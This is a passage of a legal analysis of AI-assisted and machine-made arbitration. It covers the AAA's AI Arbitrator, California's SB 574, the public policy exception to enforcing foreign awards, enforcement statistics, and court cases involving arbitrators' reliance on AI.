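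2. Each side uploads a position statement, its evidence and the law it relies on. The software summarises this material, and the parties correct any mistakes.
3. The software writes an account of the whole case, including a timeline and the main issues. The parties comment on it for the arbitrator's benefit.
4. A human arbitrator reviews and edits the software's summary of the key issues. The software then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.
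5. The software drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it where necessary, signs it and issues it.

Despite its name, the AI Arbitrator therefore produces AI-assisted decisions, provided the human arbitrator judges the merits. The parties cannot easily check this because they never see the analysis in the fourth step or the draft award in the fifth. If the seat were in the Netherlands, the losing party could raise the Article 1036 objection. Law360 expects challenges to focus on disclosure, fair procedure and whether the human exercised independent judgment.

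The design of the software affects how much judging the arbitrator does. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026 list a corrected fault that had let arbitrators move on to the sums awarded before giving the required feedback on the key issues, and another that had made a binding award the default when someone filed a case. A third fault, still open at the time, could make a page wrongly show that the claimant had submitted no position statement. An arbitrator might miss that error by skimming the software's summary instead of reading the file.

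The AAA advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. The time figure does not fit well with another AAA estimate, which Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* reports, that a small construction case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a saving of 40–50%. Both estimates came before the tool had much of a record. The 20–25% figure seems to come from early testing, as Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* describes it. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) notes that the tool had not yet issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, had spoken of a flood of requests, but a request from one party is not enough to start a case. The AAA does not appear to have published a case count since.

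Law360 had warned that other fields might lack a comparable stock of past cases decided on documents, but the AAA expanded the service anyway. In February 2026, its technology chief, Didia (2026), in *Practical Exposure to AI*, presented commercial disputes as a planned next step, and the AAA has since opened the tool to them. The tool still handles only two-party claims for money decided on documents alone. It is not clear what the AAA used to prepare the software for commercial disputes.

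Two things limit the tool's use for jurisdictional arbitrage. In its launch statement, AAA-ICDR deferred disputes with cross-border elements to a later phase. The tool also needs both parties to take part, and its release notes describe cases closing after a missed deadline, so it looks poorly suited to collecting from debtors who never reply.

### Services with no human decision-maker

The AAA also runs software that produces a non-binding decision with no human involved. In March 2026 it announced the Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to simulate how an arbitrator might decide a documents-only case (American Arbitration Association, 2026). One party uses it alone to plan its case or decide whether to settle. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator* warns users not to confuse the simulator with the AI Arbitrator.

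The technology for a machine-made award exists, but an agreement to be bound by it is missing. Two companies could sign a contract promising to pay whatever a program decided. Even if a court refused to call the result an arbitral award, it might enforce the promise as an ordinary contract, much as it would enforce a clause letting an independent valuer set a price. But the creditor would then have to sue on the contract and win, without the New York Convention's rules for enforcing awards.

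A few small companies have gone further than the AAA. In 2025 an American start-up began marketing Arbitrus, a language model meant to act as the arbitrator, on the theory that the Federal Arbitration Act would make its awards enforceable. No reported court ruling seems to address any of its awards, and no state appears to advertise itself as a seat for machine-made awards.

### Which governments are tightening the rules?

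California has gone furthest in restricting arbitrators' use of generative AI. Its governor signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026, and the law should take effect on 1 January 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), an arbitrator may not delegate "any part" of the decision-making process to a generative AI tool, and may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties. The state Senate had passed an earlier version 39 to 0. The AAA opposed the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026).

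The AAA says its software never decides anything, which would put the AI Arbitrator outside the ban. But "any part" is broad, and software that picks out the key issues, analyses them and drafts the award arguably does part of the deciding. While the bill was pending, Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded that arbitrations based in California could not use the tool if the bill passed. By July, more than two months before the governor signed it, the AAA's platform no longer offered binding arbitration in California, though parties there could still ask for a non-binding decision. The release notes give no reason for the change.

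The new law has gaps. The bill defined generative AI as a system that can produce synthetic content such as text or images, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)*. A simpler program that applied fixed rules, for example by checking whether rent had arrived and adding interest, would probably fall outside that definition, even though it could decide a case without a human. The version Reed Smith examined also set no penalty for arbitrators, so enforcement would depend on losing parties going to court.

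Federal law is a bigger threat to the ban. A Senate analysis had raised questions about how far the state could regulate arbitrators' use of AI, according to Daily Journal's *California tests its authority to regulate AI use in arbitration* (2026). The Federal Arbitration Act overrides state rules that put arbitration at a disadvantage, and someone who wanted to use an AI arbitrator could argue that SB 574 does this. If a court agreed, the ban would have little effect on contracts that cross state or national borders. But the Act can protect an AI arbitrator only if the process counts as arbitration, which is the unsettled question above.

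California's rule for employers is less strict. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, describes another law signed that day, which bars employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. A manager can therefore use software for most of the work, as long as a person reviews the result.

India may follow with rules for its courts. On 3 June 2026 its Supreme Court published 57 draft regulations that would keep AI "strictly subservient to human judgment" and make the human decision-maker solely accountable. A month later the court criticised two company-law tribunals for relying on precedents that AI had invented. The drafts do not cover arbitration, and *Beyond the Courtroom*, a Kluwer Arbitration Blog post by two Indian practitioners, advises against applying them to it wholesale because the parties' lawyers, the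 tribunal and the institution all use AI in different ways. The post does consider one question from the drafts relevant to arbitration, namely where assistance ends and adjudication begins, and says that arbitral bodies' existing guidelines answer it only in general terms.

Judges can restrict AI without legislation. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports a Canadian decision, apparently the first of its kind, that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. A company choosing a host state therefore cannot assume that its courts will accept AI use just because its statutes don't mention AI.

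### Where could a company go today?

A company that wants AI-assisted decisions has little need to take its disputes to another jurisdiction. An arbitrator who judges the merits and signs the award satisfies even the Dutch, Spanish and Scottish rules, and the leading tool comes from an established American institution. From 2027, California will be the clearest exception.

The United States outside California is probably the most promising place for machine-made decisions, because the federal statute requires courts to follow the method of appointment in the contract. Model Law countries such as Singapore are also possible, as is France, but only for international cases. The Netherlands, Spain, Portugal and Scotland would have to change their laws first. In any of the countries where this is possible, the safest disputes to give to software would be claims for money between companies, provable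 from documents, under a clause that names the software and that both sides' lawyers have read.

The coffee-machine company has a weaker case. Its cafés signed standard leases, and many never answer a claim. AI-assisted decisions at home might also suit it better than machine-made ones abroad. If software cut the €600 home cost in the invented example above by the 35–45% that the AAA advertises, a claim would be worth €1,410 to €1,470 at home, compared with €1,368 abroad.

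## What does the public policy exception cover, and how often does it succeed?

A host state's permission does not bind courts in the enforcing state. Their broadest ground for refusing enforcement is the public policy exception. None of the main treaties defines the exception, so its scope depends on how judges have interpreted it.

### From Story to Cardozo

The exception grew out of the older question of why a judge should ever apply another country's law. Joseph Story, a US Supreme Court justice, answered in *Commentaries on the Conflict of Laws* (1834) that courts do so out of comity, the respect that states choose to show one another. Because this respect is voluntary, it has limits. Story thought courts should presume that their own government accepts a foreign law unless it is "repugnant to its policy, or prejudicial to its interests". That exception is wide, since almost any foreign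 law that costs local people money is prejudicial to someone's interests.

The German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny proposed a narrower exception in 1849. He argued that nations with a shared legal culture form a community, and that a judge should apply the law of the place where a legal relationship naturally belongs, even if that law is foreign. A judge could depart from this rule when a local law, such as a ban on polygamy, rested on moral or public grounds so strict that it left no room for foreign law, or when a foreign institution, such as slavery, did not exist in the judge's own legal system. Savigny expected both exceptions to shrink as legal systems developed.

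Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, wrote the best-known American version of the exception in 1918. According to Quimbee's *Loucks v. Standard Oil Co. of New York*, Standard Oil employees negligently killed Everett Loucks in Massachusetts. Loucks's family lived in New York and Standard Oil was based there, so the estate sued in New York under a Massachusetts statute. That statute based damages on how blameworthy the employer was, while New York's law compensated the family for its loss. Standard Oil objected to New York courts enforcing a rule so different from New York's.

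Cardozo let the claim proceed. He held that a court could refuse to enforce a right created elsewhere only if enforcing it would violate "some fundamental principle of justice, some prevalent conception of good morals", or a deep-rooted tradition of the common good. Neither a difference between two states' laws nor a judge's personal view of fairness met that standard. The test is much closer to Savigny's view than to Story's.

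### The treaties of 1927 and 1958

Loucks concerned foreign law, but the public policy exception also applies to foreign arbitral awards. The first general treaty on enforcing those awards, the Geneva Convention of 1927, gave judges broad grounds for refusal. Under Article 1, which His Majesty's Stationery Office's *International Convention on the Execution of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (1930) reprints, enforcement must not be contrary "to the public policy or to the principles of the law" of the enforcing state. A judge could therefore refuse an award that conflicted with an ordinary legal principle, even a minor one. The French text was narrower, because it referred to the principles of public law.

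The Geneva Convention also required the winner to show that the award had become final in the country where the arbitrators made it. An award did not count as final while a challenge was pending there, so a loser could block enforcement abroad by bringing one.

In 1958, the drafters of the New York Convention shifted the burden of proof to the losing party, limited the grounds for refusing enforcement to seven, and kept only the words "public policy" for this exception. An earlier draft had also mentioned "fundamental principles of the law". One commentator wrote in 1959 that removing this phrase narrowed the exception, but another argued in 1961 that the drafters had meant to widen it.

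### Parsons & Whittemore v. RAKTA

The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit settled that disagreement for the United States in *Parsons & Whittemore Overseas Co., Inc. v. Societe Generale* (1974). In 1962 Parsons & Whittemore Overseas, an American company, had agreed to build a paperboard mill in Alexandria for RAKTA, an Egyptian company, with financing from the US government. Most of the American crew left in May 1967, as war between Israel and its Arab neighbours approached. On 6 June Egypt broke off relations with the United States and expelled all Americans except those who qualified for a special visa.

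Overseas abandoned the nearly finished mill and relied on a clause excusing delays beyond its control. The arbitrators accepted that excuse only for 28 May to 30 June, because Overseas had made no serious effort to get the special visas. They awarded RAKTA $312,507 in damages and $30,000 in costs. Overseas then argued in New York that enforcing the award would violate American public policy, because a loyal American company had to leave after the two governments fell out.

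The court enforced the award. It found that the drafting history supported both broad and narrow readings of the exception, so it relied on the treaty's purpose instead. States had replaced the Geneva Convention to make enforcement easier, and a broad exception would restore the old obstacles. The court also considered reciprocity, since foreign judges might freely refuse American awards if American judges did the same to foreign ones. It concluded that a court may refuse only where enforcement would violate the enforcing state's "most basic notions of morality and justice", and cited Loucks in support. A dispute between two governments did not meet that standard, because foreign policy is not the same as public policy.

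Both arguments depend on the treaty rather than on American law, so a judge in any member state can adopt them, which probably helps explain why the test spread. *Public Policy* (Sasson, 2022) lists the phrase among the definitions that judges and arbitrators invoke most often, and India later wrote nearly the same words into a statute. American courts later applied the test strictly. *Chameleons, Unruly Horses, Golden Eagles, and Sea Dragons* (Kraszewski, 2013) reports that even anti-terrorism policy and trade sanctions do not count as public policy for this purpose.

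Critics could object that the test replaces one vague phrase with another. It also refers to the enforcing state's basic notions, which can differ between countries. The International Bar Association's *Report on the Public Policy Exception in the New York Convention* (2015) found that almost no country defines public policy by statute. Maurer's *Public Policy Exception Under The New York Convention* describes an obvious lack of uniformity between countries, but also cites the arbitration scholar Albert Jan van den Berg's view that the defence rarely works.

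### What counts as a violation

The International Law Association, a body of international lawyers, adopted a widely used definition in 2002. It covers principles that bar enforcement because of the procedure behind an award (procedural public policy) or because of its contents (substantive public policy). Sasson's examples of successful objections fall under both headings:

| Substantive public policy | Procedural public policy |
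|---|---|
| The award ordered a state to hand over part of its national waters for three years | An arbitrator was not impartial |
| One party believed that refusing to sign the arbitration clause would mean staying in prison | The tribunal did not give adequate reasons |
| The penalty was disproportionately high, or the interest rate extreme | The other arbitrators shut a colleague out of their deliberations |

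Each objection concerned something extreme, and most concerned what had happened to one particular party. Objections to ordinary unfairness are much less likely to succeed. In Parsons, the court saw nothing wrong with the tribunal's refusal to reschedule a hearing for a witness who had a lecture to give.

Courts also distinguish domestic public policy from international public policy, which, despite its name, usually comes from the enforcing state's own law. It is the smaller set of principles that the state insists on even in cases with foreign elements. French law makes the distinction explicitly, and a French court reviewing an international award considers only the smaller set. Some writers add a third category, transnational public policy, for principles that nearly all states share, such as the prohibition of bribery.

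An award can conflict with an overriding mandatory rule, a domestic rule that a court applies whatever foreign law or forum the parties chose, without violating public policy. China Justice Observer's *2018 CJO Report* (2019) describes a Hong Kong company that won an award against a Chinese buyer of genetically modified soybeans. The buyer argued that enforcement would violate public policy because importing the soybeans broke Chinese rules on modified crops. The court in Rizhao rejected this argument because the award only required the buyer to pay money. A Korean lender won a similar case against two Chinese guarantors who had never registered their guarantee, although exchange-control rules required it.

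Courts may also hold a foreign arbitration to a more relaxed procedural standard than a domestic one. The annual report on arbitration cases from China's Supreme People's Court, *最高人民法院商事仲裁司法审查年度报告（2024）* (2025), describes two awards against companies that had not taken part. In one case, a Chinese arbitration body had sent notice only to the phone number and email address in a standard contract, without checking that anyone received it, and a Chinese court refused to enforce the award. In the other, a Korean arbitrator had used the postal and email addresses in the parties' contract, as the Korean institution's rules allowed, and a Chinese court recognised the award. The Korean arbitrator did more, since the award itself reached the company by post, but the court also judged the notice by the Korean rules, which the company had agreed to.

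### When may a court refuse a judgment for unfair procedure?

Fair procedure can matter even more for court judgments than for arbitral awards, because defendants in court often have not agreed to any procedure, while arbitrating parties have. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set limits on the public policy exception in two cases under the Brussels Convention of 1968, the predecessor of today's EU regulation on judgments.

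Krombach v. Bamberski (2000) arose from the death of a French girl at the home of her stepfather, Dieter Krombach, a doctor in Germany. German prosecutors dropped their investigation, but a French court convicted Krombach in his absence and ordered him to pay damages to the girl's father. French procedure barred Krombach's lawyers from speaking because he had not appeared in person. The father then asked a German court to enforce the damages order.

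The European Court of Justice held that each state decides what its public policy contains, but that the European court reviews the limits within which national courts may rely on it. A court may refuse to enforce a judgment only if enforcement would conflict to an unacceptable degree with its own legal order, by manifestly breaching a rule which that order treats as essential. The right to a defence is such a rule, so the German court could take into account that the French court had refused to hear Krombach's lawyers. It could not rely on Krombach's other objection, that the French court had based its jurisdiction on the victim's nationality, because the convention did not let judges reconsider jurisdiction on public policy grounds.

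Marco Gambazzi, a Swiss lawyer and the defendant in Gambazzi v. DaimlerChrysler Canada (2009), at first took part in the English proceedings. The High Court in London froze his assets and ordered him to disclose information and documents. He did not fully comply, so the court barred him from defending the case any further and gave judgment as if he had never appeared. The creditors sought to enforce the judgment in Milan, and the Italian court asked the European Court of Justice whether it could refuse enforcement.

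The answer was that courts may restrict the right to a defence for good reasons, such as the efficient running of a trial, but the restriction must not be a manifest and disproportionate infringement of that right. The Italian court had to assess the proceedings as a whole, including:

- whether Gambazzi could contest the disclosure order before the English court made it, and ask the court to change or cancel it afterwards;
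- whether the English court considered the reasons for not complying, including the claim that disclosure would breach a lawyer's duty of secrecy;
- whether the English court examined, before giving judgment, if the creditors' claims were well founded;
- whether Gambazzi could appeal.

The Italian court had to check that these safeguards existed without deciding the case again. This takes more work than applying a flat rule and gives defendants less certainty, because a serious restriction at one stage can be excused if the original court offered a real chance to object at another. Krombach's case was easier because French law allowed him to be heard only if he appeared in person.

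### How India widened the exception and narrowed it again

The exception can change quickly within one country, as it has in India. In Renusagar v. General Electric (1994), India's Supreme Court read public policy narrowly for foreign awards, limiting it to the fundamental policy of Indian law, the interests of India, and justice or morality.

The court then widened the exception for domestic awards in ONGC v. Saw Pipes (2003). A supplier had delivered pipes late to ONGC, the state oil company, which deducted the compensation fixed in the contract. The arbitrators ordered ONGC to return the money because it had not proved any loss. The Supreme Court thought the arbitrators had misapplied Indian contract law, and held that an award violates public policy if it is "patently illegal". This let judges correct legal mistakes, which Article V does not allow for foreign awards. In 2011 the court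 extended the wider reading to foreign awards, but reversed itself in Shri Lal Mahal v. Progetto Grano (2013).

Parliament amended the statute in 2015 so that an award conflicts with public policy only if fraud or corruption affected it, or if it violates the fundamental policy of Indian law or "the most basic notions of morality or justice". Judges may not review the merits when they apply the fundamental policy ground. Patent illegality remains a ground only for purely domestic awards.

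The disagreement continued after the wording was narrowed. In February 2020 the Supreme Court enforced four foreign awards in Vijay Karia v. Prysmian and criticised the losing side for trying to reopen the merits. Two months later, in NAFED v. Alimenta, it refused to enforce a London award against an Indian cooperative that had failed to export groundnuts. The cooperative had needed government permission for the shipment and had not received it. The soybean buyer in Rizhao had made a similar argument and lost, although both awards ordered only the payment of money.

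### China's rule on refusals

China reduces such variation by requiring lower courts, since 1995, to get approval from the Supreme People's Court before refusing to enforce a foreign award. They can enforce one without approval. According to the Supreme People's Court's annual report, it decided 28 referrals in 2024 and disagreed with the lower court's proposal in 18 of them. Most of the referrals concerned domestic arbitration, and only two involved foreign awards. The referral rule therefore favours enforcement by correcting lower courts and perhaps by discouraging them from proposing a refusal.

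Chinese courts have nevertheless used the public policy ground to protect their own authority. China Justice Observer knew of only two refusals on that ground by 2018. The first, Hemofarm (2008), concerned arbitrators who had ruled on matters that Chinese courts had already decided. In the second, the charterer Palmer Maritime won a London award over lost cargo against a Chinese company that had sued in Guangzhou instead of taking part in the arbitration. In 2017, a year after the award, the Guangzhou court held the arbitration clause invalid, and in 2018 a court in Tianjin refused to enforce the award because doing so would contradict that ruling. The losing party can therefore sometimes block enforcement by getting a domestic ruling first.

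France has moved in the opposite direction from India on awards involving alleged corruption. *The French approach to enforcement of arbitral awards, international public policy* (Nataf, 2023) describes how French courts used to make only a limited check of such awards. They now re-examine them fully, accept new evidence, and let a party raise corruption for the first time at this stage. English judges have left more of the issue to the arbitrators. Sasson cites an English ruling that gave the court very little scope to reopen a question of illegality that the tribunal had the power to decide.

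### How often do courts refuse?

Arbitration lawyers often estimate that courts give effect to about 90% of international awards. Two large studies tested this estimate and reached quite different results, mainly because they collected their cases differently.

The global study behind Sasson (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of National Court Judgements in Commercial Arbitration*, covers 553 decisions on enforcing awards and 504 on setting them aside, from courts in 74 jurisdictions between January 2010 and June 2020. Courts enforced the award in 73% of the enforcement cases. Losing parties raised public policy in 44% of those cases and succeeded in 19% of these attempts, which works out to about 8% of all enforcement decisions, or roughly 46 of 553. Public policy challenges also succeeded in about 8% of the decisions on setting awards aside.

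All of those decisions came from a commercial database for lawyers, whose editors choose cases of interest to arbitration specialists. The editors have little reason to publish short decisions that enforce undisputed awards, so refusals are probably over-represented, a bias Sasson acknowledges.

In *Do National Courts Really Give Effect to 90% of All International Arbitral Awards?* (2024), Drahozal, Childress and colleagues measured how much such databases miss. They searched the dockets of American federal courts, which list every case filed, and found 960 petitions to confirm, enforce or set aside international awards between 2011 and 2019. The database used in the global study contained opinions from only 92 of them. In the fuller sample, courts accepted a substantive objection in 3.3% of decided petitions, and in 5.7% of those that the loser contested. Adding procedural failures, such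 as the court's lack of authority over the debtor, raised these figures to 8.0% and 14.6%. They published no separate figure for public policy, but it cannot exceed 3.3% of decided petitions.

| Source | Sample | Years | Refused on any ground | Refused on public policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sasson | 553 published enforcement decisions, 74 jurisdictions | 2010–2020 | 27% | About 8% |
| Drahozal and colleagues | 727 decided petitions, US federal courts | 2011–2019 | 8.0% | At most 3.3% |
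| China Justice Observer | 25 Chinese cases on foreign awards | 2018 | 1 case | 1 case |
| Supreme People's Court | 42 Chinese cases on foreign awards | 2024 | None | None |

The American sample also leaves out 127 petitions that ended in settlement and 99 that the applicants withdrew. A losing party with a strong objection may have used it to negotiate a discount, and that case would not appear as a refusal. The Chinese figures need the same caution, because eight of the 25 applicants in 2018 withdrew and the 2024 report does not show how many of the 42 applications ended in enforcement. China Justice Observer also reports three refusals among 81 cases from 2015 to 2017, but its summary does not give the grounds.

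Creditors' choices distort all these numbers. A creditor can avoid strict courts if the debtor has assets elsewhere, so a strict country may have a low refusal rate simply because few people bring doubtful awards there.

### What the record predicts for a new objection

Suppose a court treated the award produced by the leasing company's software like any other foreign award, and the café raised an objection that no court had considered before. In the American study, courts denied 14.3% of decided petitions involving awards from foreign seats, counting procedural failures. In the invented example, the foreign route stopped being worthwhile for a €2,000 debt at a refusal rate of 29%, well above the rate in the study. For a €200,000 debt, the threshold was only 13%, so the ordinary risk of refusal could already make that route unattractive.

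These rates may understate how often courts would refuse enforcement against small debtors. The studies mostly cover disputes between businesses that had signed a commercial contract, and a court might have more sympathy for a café owner with a standard lease. But the losing party usually has to raise the objection, and losing parties did not contest the outcome in 59.4% of the American petitions.

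The way the café frames its objection could matter a lot. If it argues only that its own country's law forbids this way of deciding disputes, it is in the same position as the soybean buyer, and most courts would probably want to know why that rule is fundamental. If it can prove that the tribunal relied on material it never had a chance to answer, its case looks more like Krombach's. This argument also fits Article V's separate ground for a party that could not present its case, so the café would not have to rely on public policy alone.

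The first few rulings on a new public policy objection would be a poor guide to its eventual success rate. The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that parties settle disputes whose outcome they can predict and litigate the uncertain ones. Early cases on a new objection are uncertain, so courts could easily divide on them. India's Supreme Court dropped its broad reading of public policy for foreign awards after two years.

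The French corruption cases show that judges can also widen an exception and keep it wide. Those judges could rely on a 1997 treaty in which dozens of states had promised to make bribing foreign officials a crime, as well as on French disapproval of bribery. No comparable treaty supports an objection to awards made by software. A state that wants its courts to refuse such awards would therefore do better to pass a statute declaring human judgment a fundamental requirement, even for awards made abroad, than to wait for judges to read that requirement into "public policy".

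## Would an award written by a machine be enforced under the New York Convention?

A café resisting a machine-made award could argue public policy, and three other grounds in Article V could also fit. A judge might first ask whether software can produce an "award" at all, since the treaty covers only awards. No court asked to enforce a foreign award seems to have ruled on that question or on whether those grounds apply to a machine's decision. The nearest evidence is a Canadian ruling on a domestic award and an American case that ended on a point of jurisdiction.

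### Does an award need a human author?

Article I of the New York Convention covers awards by arbitrators whom the parties appoint for a particular case and awards by "permanent arbitral bodies", and it does not specify that either must be human.

Two of the three specialists in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Debate* (2026) start from the fact that the Convention does not say whether an arbitrator must be human. Federico Ast, who founded the online dispute platform Kleros, suggests that in the 1950s this may have gone without saying. He thinks the treaty requires only a binding decision from a competent tribunal under a valid agreement. Pietro Ortolani, a professor of digital conflict resolution at Radboud University, notes that some countries let companies serve as arbitrators, so it is hard to claim that legal systems share a rule limiting the role to natural persons.

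The third, the London arbitrator Sophie Nappert, sees arbitration as part of the rule of law and argues that people want others to rule them thoughtfully, not mechanically. In her view, an award contains a human element that AI may enhance but not replace. She also doubts that software can give reasons, because reasoning depends on knowledge, and knowledge has always required someone who knows.

Ortolani's example is weaker than it looks, because a company that serves as arbitrator still decides through its staff. The same was true of the permanent bodies the drafters had in mind, such as the foreign trade arbitration commissions of the Soviet bloc. The Convention's wording leaves room for software, but its drafters did not intend that in 1958.

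That does not settle the matter, because general words in long-lived treaties can take on new meanings. In 2009 the International Court of Justice read "commerce" in an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua to include tourism. The New York Convention refers to arbitration agreements in "letters or telegrams". In 2006 UNCITRAL recommended that courts not treat that list as complete, which helped extend it to email. Ortolani thinks a similar recommendation on AI is more realistic than an amendment, which might bind only some member states for years.

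A different difficulty with Nappert's argument is that the Convention does not require reasons. American arbitrators often give only the result in commercial cases, and courts enforce those awards. If an award can be valid without showing any reasoning, reasoning can hardly be part of its definition. Nappert could answer that a human still did the reasoning, but then whether a document is an award would depend on how the decision was made, which a judge cannot tell from the document.

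The answer would matter a good deal to the leasing company. The café has to prove most of the grounds for refusal in Article V, but the company first has to produce an award. If a judge decided that software cannot make one, the company would lose at the outset whatever the lease said, because two parties cannot turn a document into an award by calling it one. The textual reading seems better supported. A judge who disliked machine-made decisions could also more easily refuse enforcement on public policy grounds, without redefining "award".

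### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

The Quebec Superior Court is the only court to have set aside an award because of AI, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A company that runs a residential care home claimed C$1,225,000 from a Montreal health authority for 2019 to 2022, when the home had beds available and received nothing. A national agreement with the care homes' association required a written notice of disagreement within 90 days, followed by arbitration before a single arbitrator from a list of ten. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, and the association sent its notice in August 2024.

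The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard the two sides for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late. The award's reasoning relied on five authorities that did not exist: a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. The reference numbers for the three court decisions belonged to unrelated cases.

The care home and the association first argued that the award violated public policy, because Quebec law does not let a contract change the legal time limit for suing. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this because a court examines whether the result of an award offends public policy, and an arbitrator's mistake of law is not enough. The care home and the association had also claimed that the arbitrator denied them a hearing, but they withdrew that argument before the judge ruled on it.

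They won on the ground that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. Quebec's code of procedure does not mention AI, so Sheehan derived a rule against delegation from four considerations:

- Parties choose an arbitrator for personal qualities, and may expect that person to decide.
- Writing reasons is part of deciding, because a judge often discovers only while writing that a first impression was wrong.
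- An arbitrator must keep deliberations secret, which rules out consulting outsiders about the outcome.
- Arbitration depends on public confidence that the chosen person made the decision.

The rule allows research assistants, clerks and translation tools, as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasons. Sheehan also saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool.

The health authority argued that the court needed expert evidence to find that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan applied the ordinary civil standard, which asks what is more likely than not, and held that delegation was the unavoidable conclusion because every authority was fictitious. The lapse was serious because those authorities were central to the reasoning, and a proper check might have led the arbitrator to reconsider. The court set the award aside and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator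 within 60 days. It added that an award in which AI had played a minor part might survive.

Invented citations may not show that an arbitrator delegated the decision to AI. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, Jeanniot told a trade journal that the award came from an independent assessment of the case, and that a legal AI tool only added authorities afterwards, which Jeanniot did not check. If that is right, a human judged the merits and then cited carelessly, which is closer to the kind of error courts normally leave alone. The false authorities also may not have changed the outcome. In rejecting the public policy argument, Sheehan relied on a real appeal court decision that had upheld a similar notice requirement. But another arbitrator had reached the opposite result on the same issue, so a more careful award might have gone the other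 way.

The ruling is only indirect evidence about foreign enforcement. Sheehan was using the power of a court at the seat to annul a domestic award under Quebec law. The grounds in the Quebec code closely resemble those in Article V, so foreign judges could borrow the reasoning, though a Montreal trial court's ruling would not bind them. But a Dutch judge applying Article V would look first to the parties' agreement on procedure, and to Quebec law only if there was no such agreement. The Dutch judge could also enforce the award despite the defect.

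### LaPaglia v. Valve

An American case raised the same complaint a year earlier. John LaPaglia, a customer of the online game store Steam, claimed about $3,267 from its owner, Valve, saying that Valve's breaches of competition law had made prices too high. An AAA arbitrator heard the claim together with those of 22 other customers and awarded LaPaglia nothing. In April 2025 LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, partly because the arbitrator had allegedly "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI.

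The evidence that the arbitrator had relied on AI was thin. According to the petition, as summarized in Aceris Law's *When Arbitrators Use AI* (2025), he mentioned having used ChatGPT to write an article about an aviation club, and he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galapagos. The 29-page award came out fifteen days after the last brief and contained statements that LaPaglia could not find in the evidence, including one that the children's game platform Roblox had horror elements. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) quotes both sides' filings. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a human wrote the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that the style suggested AI. Valve replied that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration for filing citations that AI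 had made up.

A chatbot's opinion about who wrote a paragraph is weak evidence, and a tired human could have written the Roblox remark from memory. The US District Court for the Southern District of California weighed none of this in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025). The judge dismissed the case because it raised no question of federal law and the amount at stake did not exceed $75,000. Valve told the court that a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award in June.

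That obstacle would not arise for the café if the leasing company tried to collect in the United States. The federal statute that implements the New York Convention lets federal courts hear these cases regardless of the sum, so an American judge might have to rule on a machine-made award for €2,000.

There seems to have been no later ruling on an AI-written award. The closest is *FJL v TGO*, a South African decision of July 2026 about a judge who cited a nonexistent case in a judgment. The court made no finding on whether the judge had used AI.

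### What the café would have to prove, and what its consent would change

The café's most natural argument is that the tribunal or its procedure departed from the agreement. It would have to show what the lease promised and that the company did something else, which is easy if the lease or the tribunal's own order restricted AI but harder if the lease mentions only "an arbitrator". Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Can AI-Assisted Arbitral Awards Survive Enforcement Under the New York Convention?* takes the narrow view that, without an express restriction, this ground does not oblige an arbitrator to disclose AI use. Ast takes the wider view that a signature on an award implies that the signer thought about the case, so an award that nobody thought about departs from the agreement even if the contract never mentioned AI.

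The Quebec ruling fits Ast's view, as does a 2025 survey by Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case, in which 91% of practitioners expected to use AI for legal research but most were reluctant to let it draft awards. Professional guidelines also fit this view. For example, those of the Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center forbid arbitrators to delegate "any part of their personal mandate" to an AI tool. But such guidelines help the café directly only if the parties or the tribunal adopted them.

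Consent cures this defect almost completely, because a decision by the software is the agreed procedure if the lease names it. A party can also lose the objection by keeping quiet. In England, someone who takes part in an arbitration without objecting usually cannot object later, unless reasonable diligence would not have revealed the problem. A café that learned of the software only from the award could still object.

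The café might argue instead that it could not present its case. It would have to point to something in the award that came from outside the file, show that it had no chance to respond to it, and persuade the judge that a response could have mattered. In *P v. D* (2019), an English court set aside an award that rested on a finding nobody had put to the relevant witness. A program that added its own facts about the coffee trade, or invented a precedent, would create much the same problem.

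A court would probably not refuse enforcement just because software, rather than a person, read the café's arguments. The café would still have presented its case, and the software might have read the file more thoroughly than a busy arbitrator. But the Quebec court quoted a maxim that whoever decides must hear. A judge who thought that only a person can hear could treat every machine-made award as a denial of a hearing.

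Consent is a weaker defence of an award when a party had no chance to reply. Businesses often agree to have disputes decided on documents alone, and courts enforce the awards. But a café that agrees to a decision by software has not agreed to lose on material it never saw. A clause that removed any chance to reply would be hard to defend even between large companies, and a judge could still refuse to enforce the award on public policy grounds.

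The easiest ground to prove is that a court at the seat has set the award aside, since the café needs only a copy of that court's decision. A likely defect is not enough until a court has acted on it. Ortolani gives the example of the Netherlands, where the law requires a human arbitrator and a court could annul a machine's decision or treat it as never having existed. Mayer Brown thinks a French court could annul an award if AI had effectively replaced the arbitrator. It cites Article 1450, although French law does not extend that article to international arbitrations.

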